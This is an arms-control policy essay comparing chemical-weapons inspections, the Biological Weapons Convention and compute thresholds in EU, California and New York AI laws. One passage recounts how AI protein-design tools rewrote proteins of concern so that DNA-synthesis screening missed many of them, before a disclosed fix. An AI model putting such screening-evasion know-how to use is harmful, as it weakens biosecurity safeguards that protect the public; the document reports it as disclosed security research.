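### The inspection nobody has asked for

A challenge inspection can take place at any site in a member's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspection can last 84 hours, and the inspectors may work round the clock.

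The procedure can take five days from notice to entry. The state gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands in the country. It can then dispute the boundary of the area, and the treaty gives it up to 108 hours after the landing before it must let the inspectors inside. The state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the landing, so the best time to move anything out is the first day after notice. Managed access applies here too, and a state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other way.

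The UK and other governments have practised for such an inspection with the OPCW, but no state has ever requested a real one. Britain did not request one after the Salisbury poisoning, nor did any of the governments that accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons.

There are several plausible reasons why no government has requested a challenge inspection. The accuser has to name a place and give its reasons, which may expose a source. The same fear kept Western governments quiet about the Novichoks. If the suspect moves the evidence in time, the inspectors will find nothing and the accusation will have made the suspect look innocent. The suspect may also respond with a request of its own. A government that wants answers without a public fight will first try milder options, such as asking for clarification through the Council or having the OPCW send experts by agreement. The first request will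 also look more hostile the longer governments go without making one.

The right may still deter some states, since any state that builds a secret plant risks a visit from inspectors. Nobody can measure that effect, but the right did not deter Syria.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals, which other countries removed in 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that all of the declared chemicals have since been destroyed and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. This was a remarkable result for disarmament in the middle of a civil war.

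Syria's declaration was incomplete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that Damascus used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and that attackers used chlorine in Douma the next year. The sarin attack suggested that Syria had not declared everything. The chlorine attack was weaker evidence of this, because any country can buy chlorine.

The OPCW's inspectors knew for years that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing. From 2014 they compared Syria's statements with other evidence and raised 26 issues that the declaration left open, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. By May 2026 they had closed seven. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and to settle the open issues. Syria did none of this,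 and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government invited the inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW says more than 100 others may also have been connected with them.

By late May 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 of these sites, collected 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former weapons experts. Their finds included rotting barrels buried in the ground. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product, and samples from January 2026 contained a second agent. In early May a team went to undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria, where it found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were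 the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Documents have been as important as samples. Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes in January and three more in March, and Flatoff reports that the total had passed 60,000 pages by June. In October the state news agency put it at around 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Such documents can lead inspectors to a depot that no instrument would have detected from a distance.

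The search in Syria has had setbacks. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that had already been reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave the country on 17 March 2026 because of the regional war and did not return for weeks. Israeli airstrikes on weapons sites after Assad's fall have made the remains harder to trace. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, who wants the work finished, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not believe a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible.

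The members rewarded the cooperation by restoring Syria's vote in July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. Syria's destruction of the 42 undeclared aerial bombs was the first such work in the country since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

Routine industry inspections could hardly have found any of this, because a rocket in a hidden depot doesn't affect the accounts of a declared factory. Visits, samples, interviews and archives did reveal it, but only after the people who held the sites and papers wanted it found. The OPCW had the same laboratories and much the same methods under Assad. Measured against the condition of timely detection, inspectors had suspicions within about a year but made the discovery only after twelve years, and by then the weapons had killed people.

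### Who pays for the search

The United States supported the search for chemical weapons remnants in Syria for much of 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, US deputy ambassador to the UN Tammy Bruce told the Security Council that finding and destroying the remnants would be costly, and she backed the OPCW's appeal for contributions. By October the United States had stopped its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned that the halt put critical work at risk.

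The United States owes more to the OPCW's regular budget than any other member, but it had paid only about 20% of its 2026 dues by mid-October, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). On 23 November, Director-General Dallafior told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the United States and reports that destruction work in Syria might have to pause. *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts the unpaid dues at about €20 million and reports that Dallafior had ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027. She also warned that operations could stop from 1 January,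 according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

Inspectors have the same rights under the treaty whether or not members pay, but they need that money to travel. Syria is now willing to open its sites, but as of May inspectors had not yet visited most of the suspected ones.

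## Why biological agents have no comparable schedules or inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is older than the chemical treaty and bans almost as much, but it has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes, other biological agents or toxins, of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty text, which the Washington security organisation NTI reproduces, covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, so a virus assembled from synthetic DNA counts as much as one taken from a sick animal. The ban is based on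 purpose, and the chemical treaty later used much the same wording about types and quantities. But no annex to the biological treaty sets how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory can justify keeping, and no member has to open the laboratory to inspectors.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and biodefence work, but many send nothing. A member that suspects another can call a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

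The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise because anthrax outbreaks can occur naturally. Wasil and colleagues recount that it took defectors to expose the programme.

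### Why a limit on stocks means little

Bacteria multiply by dividing, so a stock grows by doubling. If a government holds a stock *S* that doubles every *d* hours, and the legal limit is *L*, the stock reaches the limit after *d* × log₂(*L*/*S*) hours. With a limit of one kilogram, a stock of one gram and a doubling time of one hour, the stock has to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or ten hours. Real cultures run out of nutrients and space, so days would be more realistic.

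A stricter limit would hardly help. If the treaty cut the limit to one gram, a cheater could keep one milligram and grow it past the limit in ten doublings. The limit would also have to leave room for vaccine makers, who have good reasons to grow some dangerous organisms in bulk.

A biological programme can destroy its stock before an inspection, keep a few vials in a freezer elsewhere and grow a new stock from them afterwards. Chemical precursors don't multiply, so a plant with 0.8 tonnes has to buy or make the rest to reach 12 tonnes, which leaves records.

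Microbes do need food, though, and inspectors can track how much of it a country buys. In the 1990s UN inspectors compared Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, with what its hospitals could plausibly use. Iraq had no good explanation for about 17 tonnes that were missing, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors had used a mass balance much like the ones the OPCW does at chemical plants. But they had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and the discrepancy was enormous. A small programme's purchases would have been indistinguishable from ordinary hospital purchases.

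### The protocol of 2001

In 1994, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up an Ad Hoc Group to give the treaty a verification system, and negotiators spent the second half of the decade working on it. Lists of agents were contentious from early on. In the draft attached to the group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999), even the heading of the section on lists of agents is in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on.

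In spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It listed human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins, but the lists only helped to decide what states had to declare. As in the chemical treaty, the ban also covered unlisted agents and toxins.

Most of the declaration rules depended on the type of facility. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, their maximum-containment laboratories, many vaccine plants, and some other laboratories that combined high containment or listed agents with certain work, such as genetic modification. The closest equivalent in the chemical treaty is the rule for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, which also covers sites because of what they could do.

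A small international staff would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice. It could also have visited to clear up a puzzling declaration or to help a government that asked. The host would have decided how much the visitors saw. Suspected cheating would have been investigated separately, but a majority of the new organisation's executive council would have had to approve any investigation of a facility, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless that treaty's own council votes to stop it.

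On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no redrafting could save it. The United States had three main objections. It argued that the protocol would not catch violators, because far too many sites could make biological weapons and a violator would use an undeclared one. It also argued that visits would put trade secrets and biodefence secrets at risk, and that the protocol might weaken the export controls it ran with its allies.

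Supporters of the text, including the European Union, still thought it was worth having. They argued that declarations would give other governments something to compare with their own intelligence and would force a cheat to keep a false story consistent for years, though nobody had promised that a visit could prove a vaccine plant innocent. On secrecy, they pointed out that the host controlled access and that drug companies already let government inspectors check how they make medicines. The text also left decisions about exports to national governments. Some critics added that American negotiators had asked for several of the weak provisions that Washington now criticized.

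The reply about secrets seems good to me, even for cautious governments, since a host that can refuse inspectors access to any area risks little. The first American objection is harder to answer. The same fermenter can make a weapon one month and vaccine the next, and two weeks is plenty of time to clean it. The Defense Department had recently shown how little inspectors might see. In a project called Bacchus, it built a small working plant from commercially available equipment and made harmless bacteria in it to learn whether anyone would notice. This is a good argument against expecting much from the protocol, though a weaker one for having no protocol at all.

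### The talks in 2026

No substantive verification talks followed for two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), by a reporter who has long followed these meetings, describes a clear consensus by February that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group on compliance and verification.

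After four years, the result is an agreement to negotiate. Under the mandate proposed in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate accusations, and possibly a new agency. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The treaty has four permanent staff, and the draft would raise that to seven.

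Members still disagree about what to verify. The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Others wanted to include Article X's promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes, which is a large part of the treaty's value for many poorer members. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding", and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so any of these governments can block the result.

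Even so, the August session went better than its first day suggested. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, including nearly all the sub-paragraphs on what the verification group would discuss. That figure slightly overstates progress, since delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole draft. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse without a deal. The last session of the talks runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

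### Lists of names, and toxins by the milligram

National governments have lists even though the treaty does not. The US select agent list names about 60 pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register and accept inspections, and staff with access need an FBI security check. Britain has a similar list in its anti-terrorism law.

The American list sets no minimum quantity for living agents. One vial of a listed bacterium brings the full set of duties, because the bacteria can be grown into any amount. Quantity thresholds work for toxins, which are poisons made by organisms, because toxins behave like chemicals and cannot reproduce. Under the rules as revised in 2017, a research leader can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The thousandfold difference roughly reflects how poisonous each one is. Ricin is also on Schedule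 1 of the chemical treaty, so it has a quantity limit in both systems.

Controlling pathogens by name is difficult in borderline cases. Many have harmless relatives, and the American list has to exempt weakened vaccine strains one by one, much as the chemical schedules exempt fonofos. Organisms that someone has altered or built from parts are harder to classify. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to possess smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Virologists soon pointed out that several related viruses, including the one in the smallpox vaccine, are more than 85% identical to smallpox. The percentage measures resemblance, so it doesn't separate smallpox from its harmless close relatives.

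### Can danger be read from a sequence?

It would be better to regulate organisms by what they can do than by name. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, a 2010 report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that regulators could not do this from the genetic sequence alone, and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on interactions among many genes, and on the host and its surroundings, so a small genetic change can have a large effect or none.

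The committee thought a more modest system was feasible. Regulators could collect the known sequences of each listed agent and its relatives, and use them to decide whether a new sequence counts as that agent. A laboratory could use this system to check whether its organism is listed, but not to determine whether an unfamiliar organism is dangerous. The committee also suggested a separate warning system, without the list's legal force, for sequences that deserve a closer look.

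Companies that make DNA to order rely on a version of this. Many run software that compares the sequence a customer orders with known sequences from dangerous organisms. If the match is close enough, a person checks the order and the customer.

In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could get around such comparisons. Protein design software can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways intended to keep its shape, and therefore probably its function. The team produced tens of thousands of rewritten versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs detected the natural proteins well but missed many of the rewritten ones.

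Before publishing, the team told the makers of the screening software, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. Updated versions then caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The remaining 3% are less worrying because nobody had made the proteins, and an unknown share would have failed in a test tube. However, the 97% applies only to the design tools the team tried, and the screeners would have to repeat the exercise for better ones.

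Unfamiliar organisms no longer come only from nature. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes how American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. A harmful virus designed this way might not match anything on a list, but Article I would still ban it as a weapon.

The chemical schedules make listing abilities look easier than it is. Their structural templates work because a molecule's structure is a good guide to what it does. The link between a protein's sequence and its function is much looser, and software can now search for proteins that do the same thing as a listed one without resembling it. Regulators who want to list an ability can test for it directly, which for a pathogen may be slow, dangerous and possibly illegal. Or they can check for an easily detected sign of the ability, and expect to replace that sign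 whenever someone learns to avoid it.

Anyone setting an AI capability threshold faces the same choice. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model's weights whether it could help someone build a weapon, just as the 2010 committee could not determine virulence from a genome. But testing a model is far easier than testing a pathogen, because a model can be run on a secure computer with no risk of infecting the tester.

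### Is biology the closer analogy?

All this might suggest that people who design AI treaties should study the biological treaty instead of the chemical one. A thief can multiply a stolen vial as well as a stolen model file. Both technologies are also woven into civilian work. Lewis notes that early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce weapons. AI is at least as entangled, since the same chips and often the same model serve hospitals, banks and armies. (Arms-control theorists separate two difficulties here: telling military from civilian use, and how deeply a technology sits in the economy.)

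The usual reply is that training a leading model takes an enormous amount of hardware. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to produce logs of how they used them. The point of Bacchus, by contrast, was that a weapons plant could be small and inconspicuous. Inspectors can also count the specialised chips used for training, as they counted growth medium in Iraq, and a large training run needs far too many chips to hide in an ordinary civilian trade like the hospital trade in growth medium.

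The reply is right about training but does not refute the rest of the analogy. Daley wants the logs because seeing a building does not reveal what its chips are doing. Once training ends, running one copy of the model takes a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. AI is therefore more like chemistry until training ends and more like biology afterwards. The likeness to biology is imperfect because a contagious pathogen spreads by using its victims, while every working copy of a model needs chips and electricity that someone must supply.

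Biological weapons and advanced AI differ most in how much governments want them. CBW Events credits the biological treaty with a large part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, despite half a century without inspectors. Lewis offers a different explanation, that the weapons are unpredictable, hard to deliver and liable to infect the attacker. If he is even partly right, the treaty has mostly had to restrain governments from building something they did not much want. Governments do want advanced AI, and Daley observes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to let its rivals monitor its progress.

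## Training compute as a quantity threshold

Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to the tonnage of a chemical. Developers can count it with simple arithmetic, and they know roughly what the total will be before training starts because they have to reserve the chips, which sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A government can therefore ask for a declaration before training begins, as happens under the chemical treaty when a plant expects to use more of a precursor the next year.

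### Counting the operations

The usual rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Passing a token through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

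Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights (2×10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13). The training compute is 6 × 2×10^11 × 2×10^13, or 2.4×10^25 FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia training chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at peak. Running at 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would finish the example training run in 28 days and would take nearly four months to reach 10^26 operations.

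Some of the counting is less straightforward. Many models now use only some of their weights on each token, and N counts only the active ones, so a developer can make such a model much bigger without adding to its compute total. Chips can also work with less precise numbers. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and a plain count of operations treats both alike. Two developers could therefore run identical clusters for the same month and truthfully report totals that differ by a factor of two, a discrepancy that does not arise when precursors are measured by weight.

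### What three laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer in the example would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It would then have to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

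California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law creates two levels of duty (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any company that trains such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

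New York has mostly copied California. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act also required the training to have cost more than $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version uses California's definition instead. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

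| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Computing used to write synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
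| Who can move the line | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature |

Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, can change the answer. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight. If the developer in the example had a model with a trillion active weights write half of the 20 trillion tokens, that would take 2×10^25 FLOP and nearly double the total under the EU's rules. California's text covers "the original training run" and later changes to the model, so a developer could argue that writing the data beforehand doesn't count. A developer whose run took 9×10^25 FLOP would have good reason to argue this, because including the synthetic data could put the total over the state's threshold.

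Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 8×10^24 FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less, including fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Laboratories normally keep such figures secret. He acknowledged that publishing even this much would have some downside for Anthropic, but he thought the matter had become too important to keep quiet about.

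IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's reasoning that much of the recent gain in ability has come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He argued that regulators should therefore also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He added that the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. This can happen under California's law because a developer must report critical incidents involving its frontier models but is only "encouraged" to report those involving smaller ones.

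Jared Kaplan went further in his article of the same day. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the California and New York definitions cover only the compute used for a particular model, so they exclude the thousands of smaller experiments through which the developer learned to train it with less compute.

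When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, though he acknowledges that he cannot see their figures.

### Which models are below the line?

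McCandlish gave no figure for any single model, so outsiders have had to guess. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), reports his clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, not just pretraining. California and New York count those stages too, so the models do seem to fall below the legal threshold, unless synthetic data would push some of them over.

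Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of training runs, pointed out in the same thread that "most" allows for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. He would put Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that threshold.

Nesov's revised guess about the Opus 4 models shows how little outsiders know. He had assumed about 650 billion active weights and 120 training tokens per weight, which the rule of thumb converts to 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the legal threshold. After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives about 7×10^25. Both estimates were reasonable given public evidence such as prices and chip speeds, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

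His figures for the largest models are just as uncertain. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* he had put one model, probably Mythos 5, at 1.3×10^27. In the thread he only supposed a figure of 3×10^26 for Fable 5.0.

The participants also disagreed about what the disclosure means for treaties. backslashN called it really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less computing than the planners assumed, a secret project could use a smaller cluster. Another participant concluded that a pause under Plan A therefore could not last as long.

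Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and the methods discovered in 2026 make training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. He is right that the average Claude model matters less than the most dangerous one. But the relief might be short, since another threefold gain would lower the requirement to about 3×10^25 FLOP.

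### Why the same number buys more

A fixed amount of training compute has not held its value nearly as well as a tonne of precursor has.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured part of the change. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is a factor of nearly 1.9 per year.

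That is probably too low for frontier models. The experiments were about a million times smaller than the runs the laws cover, used only public methods and left out reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The pace may also have increased recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, though bigger training runs could account for some of that.

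Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. All three laws include it, but an operation used to train a particular skill can improve that skill much more than one used to train on general text. Two models with the same total could therefore differ greatly in how well they break into computer networks, if one developer used a tenth of its compute on hacking exercises and the other used that tenth on poetry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began rising nearly twice as fast in about April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length. This timing is what one would expect if the same amount of compute had started to produce more capability, but it doesn't prove that the new methods caused the acceleration.

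Developers can also use distillation, which copies abilities from a large "teacher" model into a small "student" by training the student on the teacher's answers. Suppose the example model, which took 2.4×10^25 FLOP to train, generates 2 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion weights. Generating the tokens takes 8×10^23 FLOP and training the student on them takes 2.4×10^23, for a total of about 10^24. The student would be weaker than its teacher, but it might keep much of one particular skill for about a twenty-fourth of the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. That would work inside one company, but a rival that had collected the teacher's answers through an ordinary customer account would be unlikely to disclose this.

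A model's training total doesn't include the computing used to run it. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses 200 times as much computing as when it writes 500, and it may solve problems that the shorter response gets wrong.

The harm a model could do also depends on how many copies of it can run. In principle, the 25,000 chips that trained the example model could then use it to generate 25 million tokens a second. Even at a quarter of that efficiency, they could run about 125,000 copies, each generating 50 tokens a second. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So the harm a finished model could do may keep growing for years after its developer files the last form about its training.

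### Does the line need to measure danger?

A defender of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Inspectors use the 200-tonne figure for unlisted fluorine compounds to choose which plants to visit, not to decide whether a plant is dangerous. They judge that on site. Regulators could use a compute threshold the same way, to select a manageable number of models for closer study and leave everyone else alone. The Carnegie Endowment describes California's thresholds in similar terms, as a way to cover the largest developers and riskiest models without burdening smaller companies.

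This seems to be the best case for counting compute, and the EU's law fits it well, since the Commission can add models that the threshold misses and developers can contest their models' inclusion. False alarms do little harm under such a system, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing.

Missed models are the harder problem. A plant just under the chemical treaty's threshold poses limited risk because small amounts of precursor make small amounts of weapon. But a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP may be more capable than an older one trained with 2×10^26, and California doesn't require anyone to review it. The disclosure was about misses of this kind. If a filter for frontier models misses several that advanced the frontier, it works poorly even for the modest purpose its defenders propose.

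Regulators should set the training compute threshold well below the amount they think is dangerous, to allow for a year or two of improvements in algorithms. A second trigger that doesn't depend on compute would also help.

### What a lower line would cost

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover more models, but perhaps still a manageable number. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. By that forecast, the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models.

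The true ratio could be larger. Both counts rely on outsiders' estimates of compute, and Nesov's revision suggests these estimates have been too high for at least some Claude models. If such overestimates are common, fewer models are above 10^26 than the forecast assumes.

The number of extra companies should be even smaller, at least under Anthropic's proposal, which applies to large developers. A start-up or university that trained a model at 2×10^25 FLOP would be unaffected. A company with a model above 10^26 has already had to write a safety plan, so its added burden would be fairly small, mostly applying the plan to more models and publishing more reports. Lowering the threshold for every developer, whatever its revenue, would be more burdensome, because even the lighter duties are a nuisance for a company of ten people.

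A lower threshold is also easier to evade. At 40% of peak speed, about 2,500 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in four months, and far more organisations have 2,500 chips than 25,000. Under the state laws, the developer supplies the compute figure. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents.

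### How often it would have to move

If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, an ability that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations *t* years from now. At the rate implied by Patel and Han's small experiments, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over three and a half years. If the threefold gain that Nesov attributes to 2026 happened every year, the same drop would take about two years. A compute threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability would have to fall at the same rate.

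Chemical schedules take at least a year to amend. If a compute threshold took a year to amend while training efficiency tripled, the new threshold would be three times too high by the day it took effect.

Lowering the threshold would also bring more companies under it. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the threshold fell by two-thirds each year, a developer whose largest training run was a tenth of the threshold, and whose computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, would cross it in about 14 months. A threshold that regulators keep tied to a fixed level of danger will eventually cover ordinary companies, which will object, with some justification, that they have done nothing new.

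California's law avoids this by trying to follow the frontier. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit models "at the frontier", and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. A threshold that follows the frontier might have to fall now to cover the efficient Claude models, then rise later if the largest training runs keep growing. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If the threshold rose, older models below it would no longer be covered, even though they would be as dangerous as before. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need separate legislation.

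Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a small regulator. But this threshold too would miss older dangers, and applying it would require knowing the size of the largest run, which developers keep secret.

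The department must also favour definitions that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first requirement well and could meet the second better than most alternatives, which may be why legislators keep using it despite its faults.

California may come to rely less on the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the state could also limit the percentage of a company's computing that goes to research and development. That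 would at least cover the experiments Kaplan described, which no limit on single training runs can cover. But regulators would have to distinguish research from customers' work on the same chips, and a company could relabel much of its research as customer work.

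## How a declaration of AI computing could be checked

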